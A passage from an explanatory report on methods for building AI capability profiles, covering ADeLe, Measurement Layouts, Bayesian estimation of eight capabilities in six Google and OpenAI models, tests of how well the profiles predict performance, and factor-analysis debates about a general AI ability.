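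Turn Bench has limits that its creator acknowledges. It does not closely resemble real work, and nobody has shown that its scores stay stable when the prompt is reworded. Anyone can also play its games online, so a future model might train on them.

Little information is available about the grand prizes. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that one went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that Hacker News users accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work, but its only evidence is their comments.

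The competition was for tests, but DeepMind's method also needs people to take them. Five testers can show that a game is playable, but evaluators would need to test hundreds of adults before they could say what percentage of the population a system outperforms.

### ADeLe: finding the level at which a system fails

Zhou and colleagues compare a system with the rated demands of test items instead of with people. For each of ADeLe's 18 dimensions, they plot the system's success rate at each demand level. The resulting "characteristic curve" normally falls as demand rises, and they summarise it as a single ability score. The usual convention for such curves is to put the ability at the level where the chance of success falls to 50%. Here is an invented example for logical reasoning:

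| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 88% | 64% | 36% | 12% |

The curve passes 50% halfway between levels 3 and 4, so the system's ability is 3.5.

Abilities and demands are then on the same scale, which makes a profile easy to use. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail, because its second ability is 2 and the item requires 4. They can also identify changes that would let it succeed, such as raising that ability or rewriting the item to demand less of it.

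An ADeLe score does not depend on how other systems perform, so it stays the same when a better model comes out. But it depends on which items go into the curve. If most of the difficult spatial items also demand specialist knowledge, a system without that knowledge will get a low spatial score. Evaluators can reduce the problem by leaving out items on which some other demand is higher than the spatial one, but they then have fewer items.

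### Measurement Layouts: estimating all capabilities together

The alternative is to consider all of an item's demands at once. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, introduced a method for this called Measurement Layouts. They illustrate it with a task from Animal-AI, the simulated arena based on animal experiments. Food disappears behind one of three walls, and the player has to know that it still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there over ramps. A single failure doesn't show which of these went wrong. But if the player does well both on tasks that require difficult navigation and on tasks that require a good memory, the most likely explanation is poor object permanence.

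A measurement layout expresses this reasoning as formulas for how a task's demands and a system's capabilities together determine the system's chance of success. Researchers then work backwards from the test results to estimate the capabilities. The profile can also include biases and a measure of random error.

Burden and colleagues tried this on 68 agents from an Animal-AI competition, using 69 simple tasks in which an agent had to find and reach a reward. They estimated each agent's navigation ability, eyesight, noise level and any preference for turning left or right. They multiplied the chances of success for navigation and eyesight because the tasks required both. An agent with a 90% chance on eyesight and a 20% chance on navigation would therefore succeed about 18% of the time, before accounting for noise. Agents with middling results sometimes had noticeably different levels of the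 two abilities, which a total score would have hidden.

Burden and colleagues' method can profile a single system without results from others, because it takes each task's demands from a description of the task rather than from records of which systems passed it. Factor analysis and ordinary item-response models need results from many test-takers, and their estimates can change whenever someone adds a new system or item. However, Burden and colleagues' method needs many varied tasks and assumptions about how capabilities combine.

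### The model step by step

Prunty and colleagues adapted Measurement Layouts to their eight capabilities and 19,535 written items. Their model uses three steps to predict whether a system will pass an item.

The first step is to calculate a margin for each capability that the item demands:

m = c − λD

Here *c* is the system's capability, *D* is the demand level, and λ (lambda) is the amount of difficulty that each level adds. Prunty and colleagues set λ to 1, so the margin is capability minus demand. A positive margin means the system has more of the capability than the item requires. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra level of demand multiplies the underlying difficulty by about 2.7. Capabilities that the item doesn't demand don't affect the result.

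The second step is to pool the margins into one number, *z*. Prunty and colleagues consider two rules, where *K* is the number of capabilities the item demands:

- **Mean:** z = α + (m₁ + … + m_K) / K
- **Soft minimum:** z = α − (1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

The intercept, α (alpha), raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. In the soft minimum, τ (tau) controls how much the weakest capability matters. When τ is close to 0, the result is almost the mean, and as τ grows, it approaches the lowest margin.

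The mean is a compensatory rule, because a strength in one capability can make up for a weakness in another. For example, someone with a poor memory for intentions can get by with careful planning. The lowest margin is a weakest-link rule, because strengths elsewhere can't make up for the weakest capability. For example, excellent spatial reasoning won't enable someone to drive if they have never learned to operate a car. Real tasks can follow either rule or fall somewhere in between.

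The third step converts *z* into a probability with an S-shaped function called a sigmoid:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives a 50% chance of success, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

Suppose a test item asks a system to plan a series of deliveries using some general knowledge and several written constraints. The system and the ratings are invented.

| Capability | System's level (c) | Demand (D) | Margin (m) | e^(−m) |
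|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 5.6 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 3 | −1.0 | 2.72 |

The system has more than enough knowledge but not enough planning ability. With an intercept of 0, the mean of the three margins is 1.43. For the soft minimum with τ = 1, we average the last column to get 0.976, then take the negative natural logarithm to get 0.02. The strict minimum is the lowest margin, −1.0.

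| Pooling rule | z | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | 81% |
| Soft minimum (τ = 1) | 0.02 | 51% |
| Strict minimum | −1.0 | 27% |

The same system could therefore look reliable or unreliable on this item, depending on a rule that the researchers choose.

Both pooling formulas divide by the number of capabilities demanded, so adding demands to an item can, oddly, raise the predicted chance of success. Suppose the delivery problem also demanded the other five capabilities, and the system met each of those demands with a margin of 3.6. The soft minimum would then predict a 72% chance of success instead of 51%, because the planning shortfall would be one margin out of eight instead of one out of three.

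### From results back to capabilities

Researchers know which items a system passed and have to work backwards through the model to estimate its capabilities. Prunty and colleagues do this with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which describes the values they consider plausible before seeing any results. For every capability, the prior is a bell curve centred on 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A sampling program then finds the combinations of capabilities that best fit both the prior and the system's record of passes and failures.

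The result for each capability is a range of values rather than a single number. If few test items give much information about a capability, its range stays wide, which makes any decision based on the profile less certain.

The pooling rule determines how much a failure lowers each capability estimate. If the system in the example fails the delivery problem, mean pooling lowers all three estimates by similar amounts. The soft minimum mainly lowers the planning estimate, because a small change in planning affects *z* about 15 times as much as the same change in information integration.

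### Testing the method on synthetic agents

Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues first tested their method on 20 synthetic agents. Each agent was a list of eight capability levels drawn at random from the prior. They used the model to simulate the agents' answers to the battery, with an average success rate of 60%, and then tried to recover the capabilities from those answers alone.

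The table shows the correlation between the true and estimated levels across the 20 agents. The percentages are the shares of items that demand each capability.

| Capability | Mean (τ = 0) | Soft minimum (τ = 1) | Soft minimum (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control (100%) | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Language (100%) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantic memory (99%) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
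| Action planning and simulation (94%) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Instrumental reasoning (92%) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Episodic memory (50%) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Social cognition (42%) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Object permanence (36%) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.79** | **0.84** | **0.85** |

With mean pooling, the method did worst on the capabilities that almost every item demands, because the data do little to distinguish them from one another (a problem of identifiability). Language and information integration both count in virtually every item, and under mean pooling only their sum affects the prediction. An agent with 5 for language and 3 for information integration would have the same chance of success on each of those items as one with 3 and 5. Knowing only the sum of two unrelated quantities with equal spread gives a correlation of about 0.7 with each, which is slightly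 higher than the method's correlations of 0.61 and 0.67.

The soft minimum helps because the lowest margin matters most, and which margin is lowest varies from item to item. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because it gave the best result for the worst-recovered capability, although τ = 2 had a slightly higher average. At τ = 1, the estimates were off by an average of 0.34 demand levels.

### Profile shape and overall level

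A profile's overall level is the average of a system's capabilities, and its shape is how far each capability lies above or below that average. Prunty and colleagues tested how well they could recover the level and the shape, first with a separate intercept for each agent and then with one intercept that all the agents shared.

| | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true shape | 0.92 | 0.92 |
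| Correlation with true level | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Effective number of independent estimates (at most 8) | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Correlation with true ranking of agents for work activities | 0.14 | 0.91 |

Separate intercepts made the overall level almost impossible to recover, because the effects of a higher level and a lower intercept cancel out. In the delivery example, raising all three capabilities by 1 raises every margin by 1, and *z* goes from 0.02 to 1.02. Lowering the intercept from 0 to −1 brings *z* back to 0.02 and the chance of success back to 51%. The same is true of every other item, so no number of test results could distinguish the two versions. The differences between the capabilities are the same in both, so the profile's shape can still be recovered.

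School marks have the same problem. If each student has a different examiner of unknown strictness, the marks show each student's best subjects but not which student is better. Having one examiner mark everyone makes the students comparable. A shared intercept does the same for AI systems, and in the test it worked about as well as giving the method the true intercept.

We still don't know how strict the single examiner is, so the overall levels are only relative. Prunty and colleagues warn that adding or removing systems may shift these levels, and they advise against comparing them between profiles estimated in separate batches. In their version, a system's profile is therefore less independent of the other systems than Burden and colleagues wanted.

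A shared intercept also assumes that only capability makes one system do worse than another on every item. If a system often ignores the required answer format and loses marks throughout the battery, a shared intercept would tend to make all its capabilities look lower than they are.

The shape of a profile depends on assumptions too. Prunty and colleagues use the same λ for every capability, so an extra level of object permanence adds as much difficulty to an item as an extra level of language. With results from only one system, they can't distinguish a capability whose levels rise more steeply in difficulty from one that the system has more of. The starting point of each scale also matters. If the raters had placed every item one level higher for language, the language estimate would rise by about 1 and the predictions would stay the same. A statement such as "this system is better at language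 than at planning" therefore partly reflects how someone wrote the two rubrics.

### What the simulation could not test

The recovery test tried the method under ideal conditions, which was worth doing because a method that fails under them is useless. Prunty and colleagues generated the synthetic answers with the same model they used to interpret them. For each value of τ they compared, they used that value both to create the answers and to analyse them. They also assumed that the demand ratings were correct, that λ was the same for every capability, and that all agents had the same intercept. The test could not have revealed whether any of those assumptions is false for real systems.

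Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave the question of whether real tasks follow their pooling rule to future work. They chose τ = 1 because it made the capabilities easier to estimate from this battery, not because they had evidence that AI systems combine capabilities that way. A wrong choice could distort a profile. If real failures follow the weakest-link rule and researchers analyse them with a rule closer to the mean, a system that fails because of poor planning will also get lower scores for memory and language.

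A more demanding simulation would generate answers with one rule and analyse them with another, to see how much error a wrong assumption causes. It should also include agents with more extreme capabilities, because 18 of the 48 estimates that Prunty and colleagues later made for real systems fall outside the synthetic agents' range of 1.08 to 4.60.

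## What do the profiles show, and do they predict performance on new tasks?

A capability profile is useful if it describes a system's real strengths and weaknesses and helps people predict how the system will do on new tasks. Prunty and colleagues published profiles of six systems but did not test whether the profiles predict performance on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions for 15 language models, most of them older.

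### Six systems from Google and OpenAI

The table gives Prunty and colleagues' estimates, with the systems ordered by how many items they passed. Capabilities and demands share a scale, so a system at 4.25 has more of a capability than a level 4 item requires. The last column shows the highest level that at least 1% of the relevant items reach.

| Capability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-5 nano | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hardest level in battery |
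|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 6.17 | 5.73 | 2.95 | 4 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 2.59 | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 2.22 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 3 |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 4.19 | 2.21 | 2.91 | 4 |
| Episodic memory | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 2.98 | 3.06 | 4 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 0.03 | 2.31 | 3 |
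| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.05 | −0.51 | 3 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.19 | 1.58 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.70** | **3.38** | **2.88** | **2.75** | **2.79** | **2.58** | |
| **Items passed** | **73%** | **68%** | **62%** | **56%** | **49%** | **45%** | |

On average, the systems were strongest in semantic memory, social cognition and language. They were weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning (working out how actions and objects can bring about a result) and object permanence.

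Prunty and colleagues describe the six profiles as "remarkably similar" in shape, though they are more alike in their weaknesses than in their strengths. Planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence are the three lowest capabilities in every system except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is much better at planning. But semantic memory, social cognition and language are the three highest only in GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 nano is fairly weak in language and social cognition, and its second-best capability is episodic memory. Correlations between pairs of profiles range from 0.95 for the two Gemini 3 models to 0.42 for GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

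Gemini 3.1 Pro's biggest lead is in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37. Both Gemini 3 models also did well on information integration and control, which includes working memory and cognitive flexibility. In knowledge and language, they had little or no advantage over the best of the other systems. Prunty and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend less on adding knowledge than on using it better to pursue a goal.

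The six systems include none from Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither Prunty and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues profiled these newer models, so we don't know whether they have the same weaknesses.

### Are the low scores real?

The three lowest capabilities were also the hardest to distinguish from the others. Many combinations of capability levels fit a system's results about equally well. If the combinations with more object permanence tend to have less planning, for example, the results can't fully separate the two. Prunty and colleagues measured this as a correlation between estimates. The strongest correlation with any other capability averaged 0.61 for planning, 0.66 for instrumental reasoning, 0.73 for object permanence, and 0.40 or lower for the other five.

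The overlap can't explain the low scores by itself. The estimates for these three capabilities have an average standard deviation of less than 0.2 levels, about half that of the others. Object permanence is almost three levels below episodic memory, so a shift of a few tenths would not change their order.

However, these margins of error are only right if the statistical model is right, and some of its results are hard to believe. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fewest items but scored by far the highest on object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, came first in instrumental reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last in episodic memory. The statistical model probably attributed some failures to the wrong capability, which can happen if its rule for combining capabilities is wrong, though Gemini 2.5 Flash may in fact be the best at object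 permanence.

The high scores are also uncertain because 19 of the 48 estimates are above the hardest level in the battery for that capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.25 on semantic memory, for example, although the battery had no level 6 items for it. That score is extrapolated from how rarely a lack of knowledge seemed to cause failures on easier items. It may be right, but checking it would require harder items.

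Prunty and colleagues also acknowledge that their mainly written battery contains too little on images, long-term planning and tool use, where they think current systems are weakest and differ most. They tested the models without the software that is usually used with them, which could make up for some weaknesses. For example, a program that keeps a record of everything in a warehouse could compensate for a model's poor object permanence.

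### What ADeLe's profiles show

Zhou and colleagues profiled models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on ADeLe's 18 dimensions. Larger models had more knowledge. Models that reason before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as one would expect, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The last result is tentative because it is based on only about 300 items. In both the Meta and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest.

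Some of ADeLe's ability scores are also above the level of its hardest items. Zhou and colleagues extended each curve beyond level 5 by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20, so scores above 5 partly depend on that assumption.

The profiles can explain why one model gets very different scores on tests meant to measure reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a competition math test. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while a hard OlymMATH item requires about level 4 and sometimes 5. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA, a science test, than on the easy version of OlymMATH, although GPQA requires less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the scientific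 knowledge that GPQA requires.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the profiles as resolving the debate over whether AI can reason, concluding that it can, "but only to a point". The profiles do explain how one researcher can report success and another failure with the same model. But they use only whether the model's answers were right, so they don't resolve the part of the debate about how it reaches them.

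### Predicting results on new items

Zhou and colleagues tested prediction by training a separate random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest estimated its model's chance of passing an item from the item's 18 demand ratings and a number for how hard the item is to guess. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest that used GloVe, an older way of representing words as numbers, and the other was a version of Meta's Llama model trained for the purpose.

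The predictors were tested in three ways. The easiest test used new items from tasks in the training data. The second used whole tasks that had been withheld from training, and the hardest used whole benchmarks that had been withheld.

They scored the predictors on ranking and calibration. The ranking score, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen item the model passed a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a predictor gives 100 items a 70% chance and the model passes 66 of them, the gap for that group is four percentage points.

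Each cell in the table gives the ranking score, followed by the calibration error in percentage points. Both are averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| | Demand ratings | GloVe | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

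On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand ratings ranked items no better than the trained Llama model's did, but they were better calibrated. Their advantage grew as the items became less familiar. Once the items had ratings, training a predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

This is the best evidence that demand ratings help predict performance on new tasks. But the predictions were worst on new benchmarks, the case that matters most to an employer, whose work is unlikely to resemble any benchmark. They also worsened more for reasoning models. The ranking score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the score for o1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the battery covers too few combinations of demands and has too few items that are hard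 for strong models. The shortage of hard items is probably worse for today's models, which are stronger than o1.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports a more favorable figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be GPT-4o's ranking score of 0.88, which comes from familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o passed 71% of the items, so always predicting a pass would already be right 71% of the time.

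### How much does the profile itself contribute?

The random forest learned to make its predictions directly from each model's passes and failures on rated items. It did not use the models' ability profiles, although Microsoft and Cambridge Judge Business School both credit the predictions to them. The random forest's success is therefore evidence for the ratings more than for the 18 ability scores that summarise a model.

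Zhou and colleagues tested the ability scores separately with a simple formula. For each dimension, the formula subtracts the item's demand from the model's ability and converts the difference into a chance of success. It then combines these chances with how easy the item is to guess to make one prediction. The best version had a ranking score of 0.76 and a calibration error of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 0.84 and 1.1 for the random forest. The ability scores also seem to come from the same battery as the items being predicted, so this wasn't a test on new tasks. A profile alone can therefore give a rough idea of which items a model will fail, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often the model will fail.

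They also tested how many dimensions the random forest needs. The table shows its ranking scores with different sets.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The 16 capabilities and areas of knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

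The last row uses only how unusual an item is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess, with no cognitive demands. These three numbers predict performance fairly well on familiar tasks, but the cognitive and knowledge demands are clearly better on new benchmarks. Six numbers predict almost as well as all 19, partly because many of the demands are correlated. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't justify having 18 dimensions, though a long profile may still help to explain a failure.

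### Cognitive tests and games

Scores on cognitive tests might also help predict how well a model handles a conversation. Momentè and colleagues compared eight open models' scores on tests of 11 abilities with their results on two large question-and-answer benchmarks and a set of dialogue games, including Taboo and Wordle.

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size and had similar benchmark scores, but they performed very differently in several games. Scores on tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both benchmark and game performance. Working memory and emotional intelligence scores had a statistically significant correlation only with game performance, and theory of mind scores were also more closely related to game performance than to benchmark performance.

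These results suggest that someone choosing a model for conversation could learn something from cognitive tests that exam-style scores don't show, but the evidence is weak. Comparing 11 abilities with two kinds of result gives 22 correlations, and about one would look significant by chance even if none were real. Larger models also tended to do better at most things, so a correlation between working memory and games doesn't show that working memory helps a model play. The models also had to answer without first reasoning in writing, which is not how people use the leading models today.

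### Matching systems to work

To match their profiles to work, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming, and kept 410 of the 539 responses after quality checks. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, writing code and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five capabilities it would need most and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

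A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability estimates, weighted by these points. Suppose an activity gets 50 points for language, 30 for planning and 20 for semantic memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score 0.5 × 5.03 + 0.3 × 4.25 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 5.04, and o4-mini would score 3.21.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, with scores from about 4.1 to 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash came second for all of them, with scores from 3.3 to 4.1. The other four systems scored between 1.7 and 3.4. Prunty and colleagues then varied how much a strength could make up for a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for every activity at every setting, except for administration at the most extreme setting.

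The ranking hardly changed, because employees gave similar answers for most activities. Planning, language, semantic memory, working memory and procedural memory received the most points for almost all of them. Someone choosing the best of these six systems didn't need the survey, because a plain average of the eight capabilities puts the same two systems first and second, as does the percentage of items passed.

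The weights mattered more among the four weaker systems. GPT-4o mini led that group for building rapport because it is relatively good at language and social cognition. A company that can only afford a small model might choose a different one for talking to customers than for scheduling. However, the differences between systems are often uncertain. On average, only about six of the 15 pairs of systems had clearly separate scores for a given activity.

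The scores are also little help in deciding which activities to hand over to AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for its best and worst activities differ by only half a level. One of the 18 activities is using physical tools or machines, including moving objects by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 4.1 for it, although a language model cannot do this without a robot. Prunty and colleagues explain that the scores are for comparing systems and are not probabilities of success. The employees said how important each capability is, but not how much of it the work demands. Two tasks would therefore look the same if language were equally important to both, even if one needed much more of it.

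A more basic problem is that the survey may miss capabilities people take for granted. Employees seldom chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition. Prunty and colleagues suspect this is because people use them without thinking, not because work doesn't need them. Capabilities that are seldom chosen get little weight, so the lowest score in most of the profiles has almost no effect on suitability, even though the profiles were supposed to reveal gaps that employers wouldn't think to check.

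Prunty and colleagues propose to fix this by rating work tasks for their demands, as they did with test items. An employer could then compare each demand with the system's capability and look for shortfalls, instead of relying on an average that can hide them. But the ratings would still describe what the task demands of a person. People rely on planning and procedural memory to write code, for example, but an AI system may write it in a different way. Only results from actual use can show whether the ratings apply to AI.

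### When two models tie

Two of the six profiles suggest that one overall score is not enough, even though the rankings barely change. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano have almost the same average (2.79 and 2.75). GPT-4o mini is far ahead in language (4.93 to 2.22) and also leads in social cognition. GPT-5 nano is ahead in episodic memory (4.51 to 2.98) and in information integration and control (4.19 to 2.21).

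If the profiles are right, the better choice between GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini depends on the work. An employer couldn't tell this from the models' averages, which are about equal, or from the percentage of items passed, which is higher for GPT-5 nano (56%) than for GPT-4o mini (49%).

Prunty and colleagues did not test whether these differences appear in real work. Researchers could test this by rating the demands of a set of work tasks, predicting from the profiles which of the two models will do better on each one, and then having both models do the tasks. Some predictions might fail because these profiles leave out propensities, such as a tendency to settle for a first attempt when the model could have done better. But if the profiles predicted the results no better than the overall scores did, they would be no more useful for choosing between the models.

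## Do AI systems' scores reveal separate abilities or one general ability?

A capability profile adds information to an overall score only if AI systems' abilities vary at least partly independently. If every system that was better at language was also better at planning and memory by the same amount, one number would be enough to describe each system. Prunty and colleagues' eight capabilities can't show whether abilities vary independently, because they came from ratings of test questions, and six systems are too few to show which abilities vary together. Other researchers have applied factor analysis to the benchmark scores of larger samples. Most have found that one factor explains much of the variation between systems, but they disagree about whether that factor is an ability.

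### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a collection of language tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict text).

The three factors were correlated. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports correlations of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning and 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling. The three-factor model also fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had expected this with so few models, and they warned that adding other kinds of task might change the factors.

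Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample and reached a different conclusion in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from the CHC model of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

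They had planned to fit a model with these four abilities and a general factor above them, but it failed because the solution gave two of the abilities negative unexplained variance, which is impossible. A single factor didn't fit well either. Their final model had a general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker one behind the tests of knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, which they calculated by averaging the tests' squared loadings on it.

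The 12 tests covered a narrow range. Two of the three reasoning tests were school mathematics, and none of the 12 measured memory span, speed or spatial ability, so the study could not have found a separate spatial factor even if one existed. The *ADELE technical blog* gives this narrow coverage as a reason why one analysis found three factors and another found one. Factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

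### Newer analyses

More recent studies also find one dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed 156 models and used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method compares the factors in the real scores with those found in random numbers. Only one factor was larger than expected by chance, and all ten benchmarks loaded on it above 0.76.

Other researchers have used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between systems, then the next best sum, and so on. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied it to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a wider range of benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*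 (2026) used only cybersecurity tasks.

| Analysis | Systems | Tests | Method | Explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | Language tasks | Factor analysis | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics | Factor analysis | 65.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of puzzles | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
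| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | Ten standard benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Varied benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | Five benchmarks | Principal components | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | Principal components | 95% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Factor analysis excludes the part of each score that is specific to one test, while principal component analysis includes it. The number of tests also affects the percentage. Even if the scores are unrelated, the first component must explain at least 20% of the variance with five tests, but only 2.5% with 40. The two highest figures in the table come from the two smallest samples, and the tests behind them cover a narrow range of abilities.

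### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer claims that the general factor rose and then fell as AI developed, based on a separate analysis of the models released in each of four periods, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
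| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers in the second period all trained larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, some developers specialised in step-by-step reasoning or in tools, and their models began to differ in what they did well.

That may be right, but the samples are tiny. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models can't support any conclusion about four benchmarks. The fall could also come from the benchmarks, because once most models get nearly full marks on a test, the remaining differences are largely chance and don't correlate. On a five-benchmark version of the analysis, average scores rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, so some of the tests were probably becoming too easy to distinguish the models.

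Krakauer also subtracted the first component from all 19 models' scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which gains in one ability come with losses in another. But the subtraction would produce nearly the same average by itself. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model left above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on all five benchmarks, the average correlation must be −1/4.

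Two pairs of benchmarks remained clearly positively correlated after the subtraction: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs might reflect real groups of abilities, but no second component passed a parallel analysis in any of the samples large enough to test.

### Is the general factor only model size?

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a general factor might just measure size. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters (weights), the usual measure of size, correlated with their general factor at 0.54. Most of the gain in scores on that factor came below 10 billion parameters.

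Kearns tested this explanation on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of puzzles, which included detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, which lets a model's size influence each capability directly. It also relates capabilities to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because scores level off near the guessing rate and near full marks.

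With both changes, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest in simple counting and in reading dates and formulas, the second in sarcasm and everyday judgements about causes, and the third in multi-step puzzles. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

Kearns's own results don't support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve split the dominant factor, and the size term had little effect. In a separate check, Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, and the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

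The three factors may partly reflect how hard the tasks are, rather than three kinds of ability, because they begin to rise at different model sizes, with the factor for many-step puzzles last. Kearns's model also allows the factors to correlate. If they do, a general factor could still underlie them, just as correlated verbal and spatial factors can be redescribed as a general factor plus two specific ones.

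Better predictions would be a good reason to prefer the structured capabilities model. Kearns left out each set of puzzles in turn and predicted the best AI systems' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The structured capabilities model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

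The general factor could be real even if it is closely linked to model size, just as height is a real trait even though better-fed children grow taller. If adding parameters improves one general ability, controlling for model size also removes part of the ability that researchers are looking for.

### The case for one general ability

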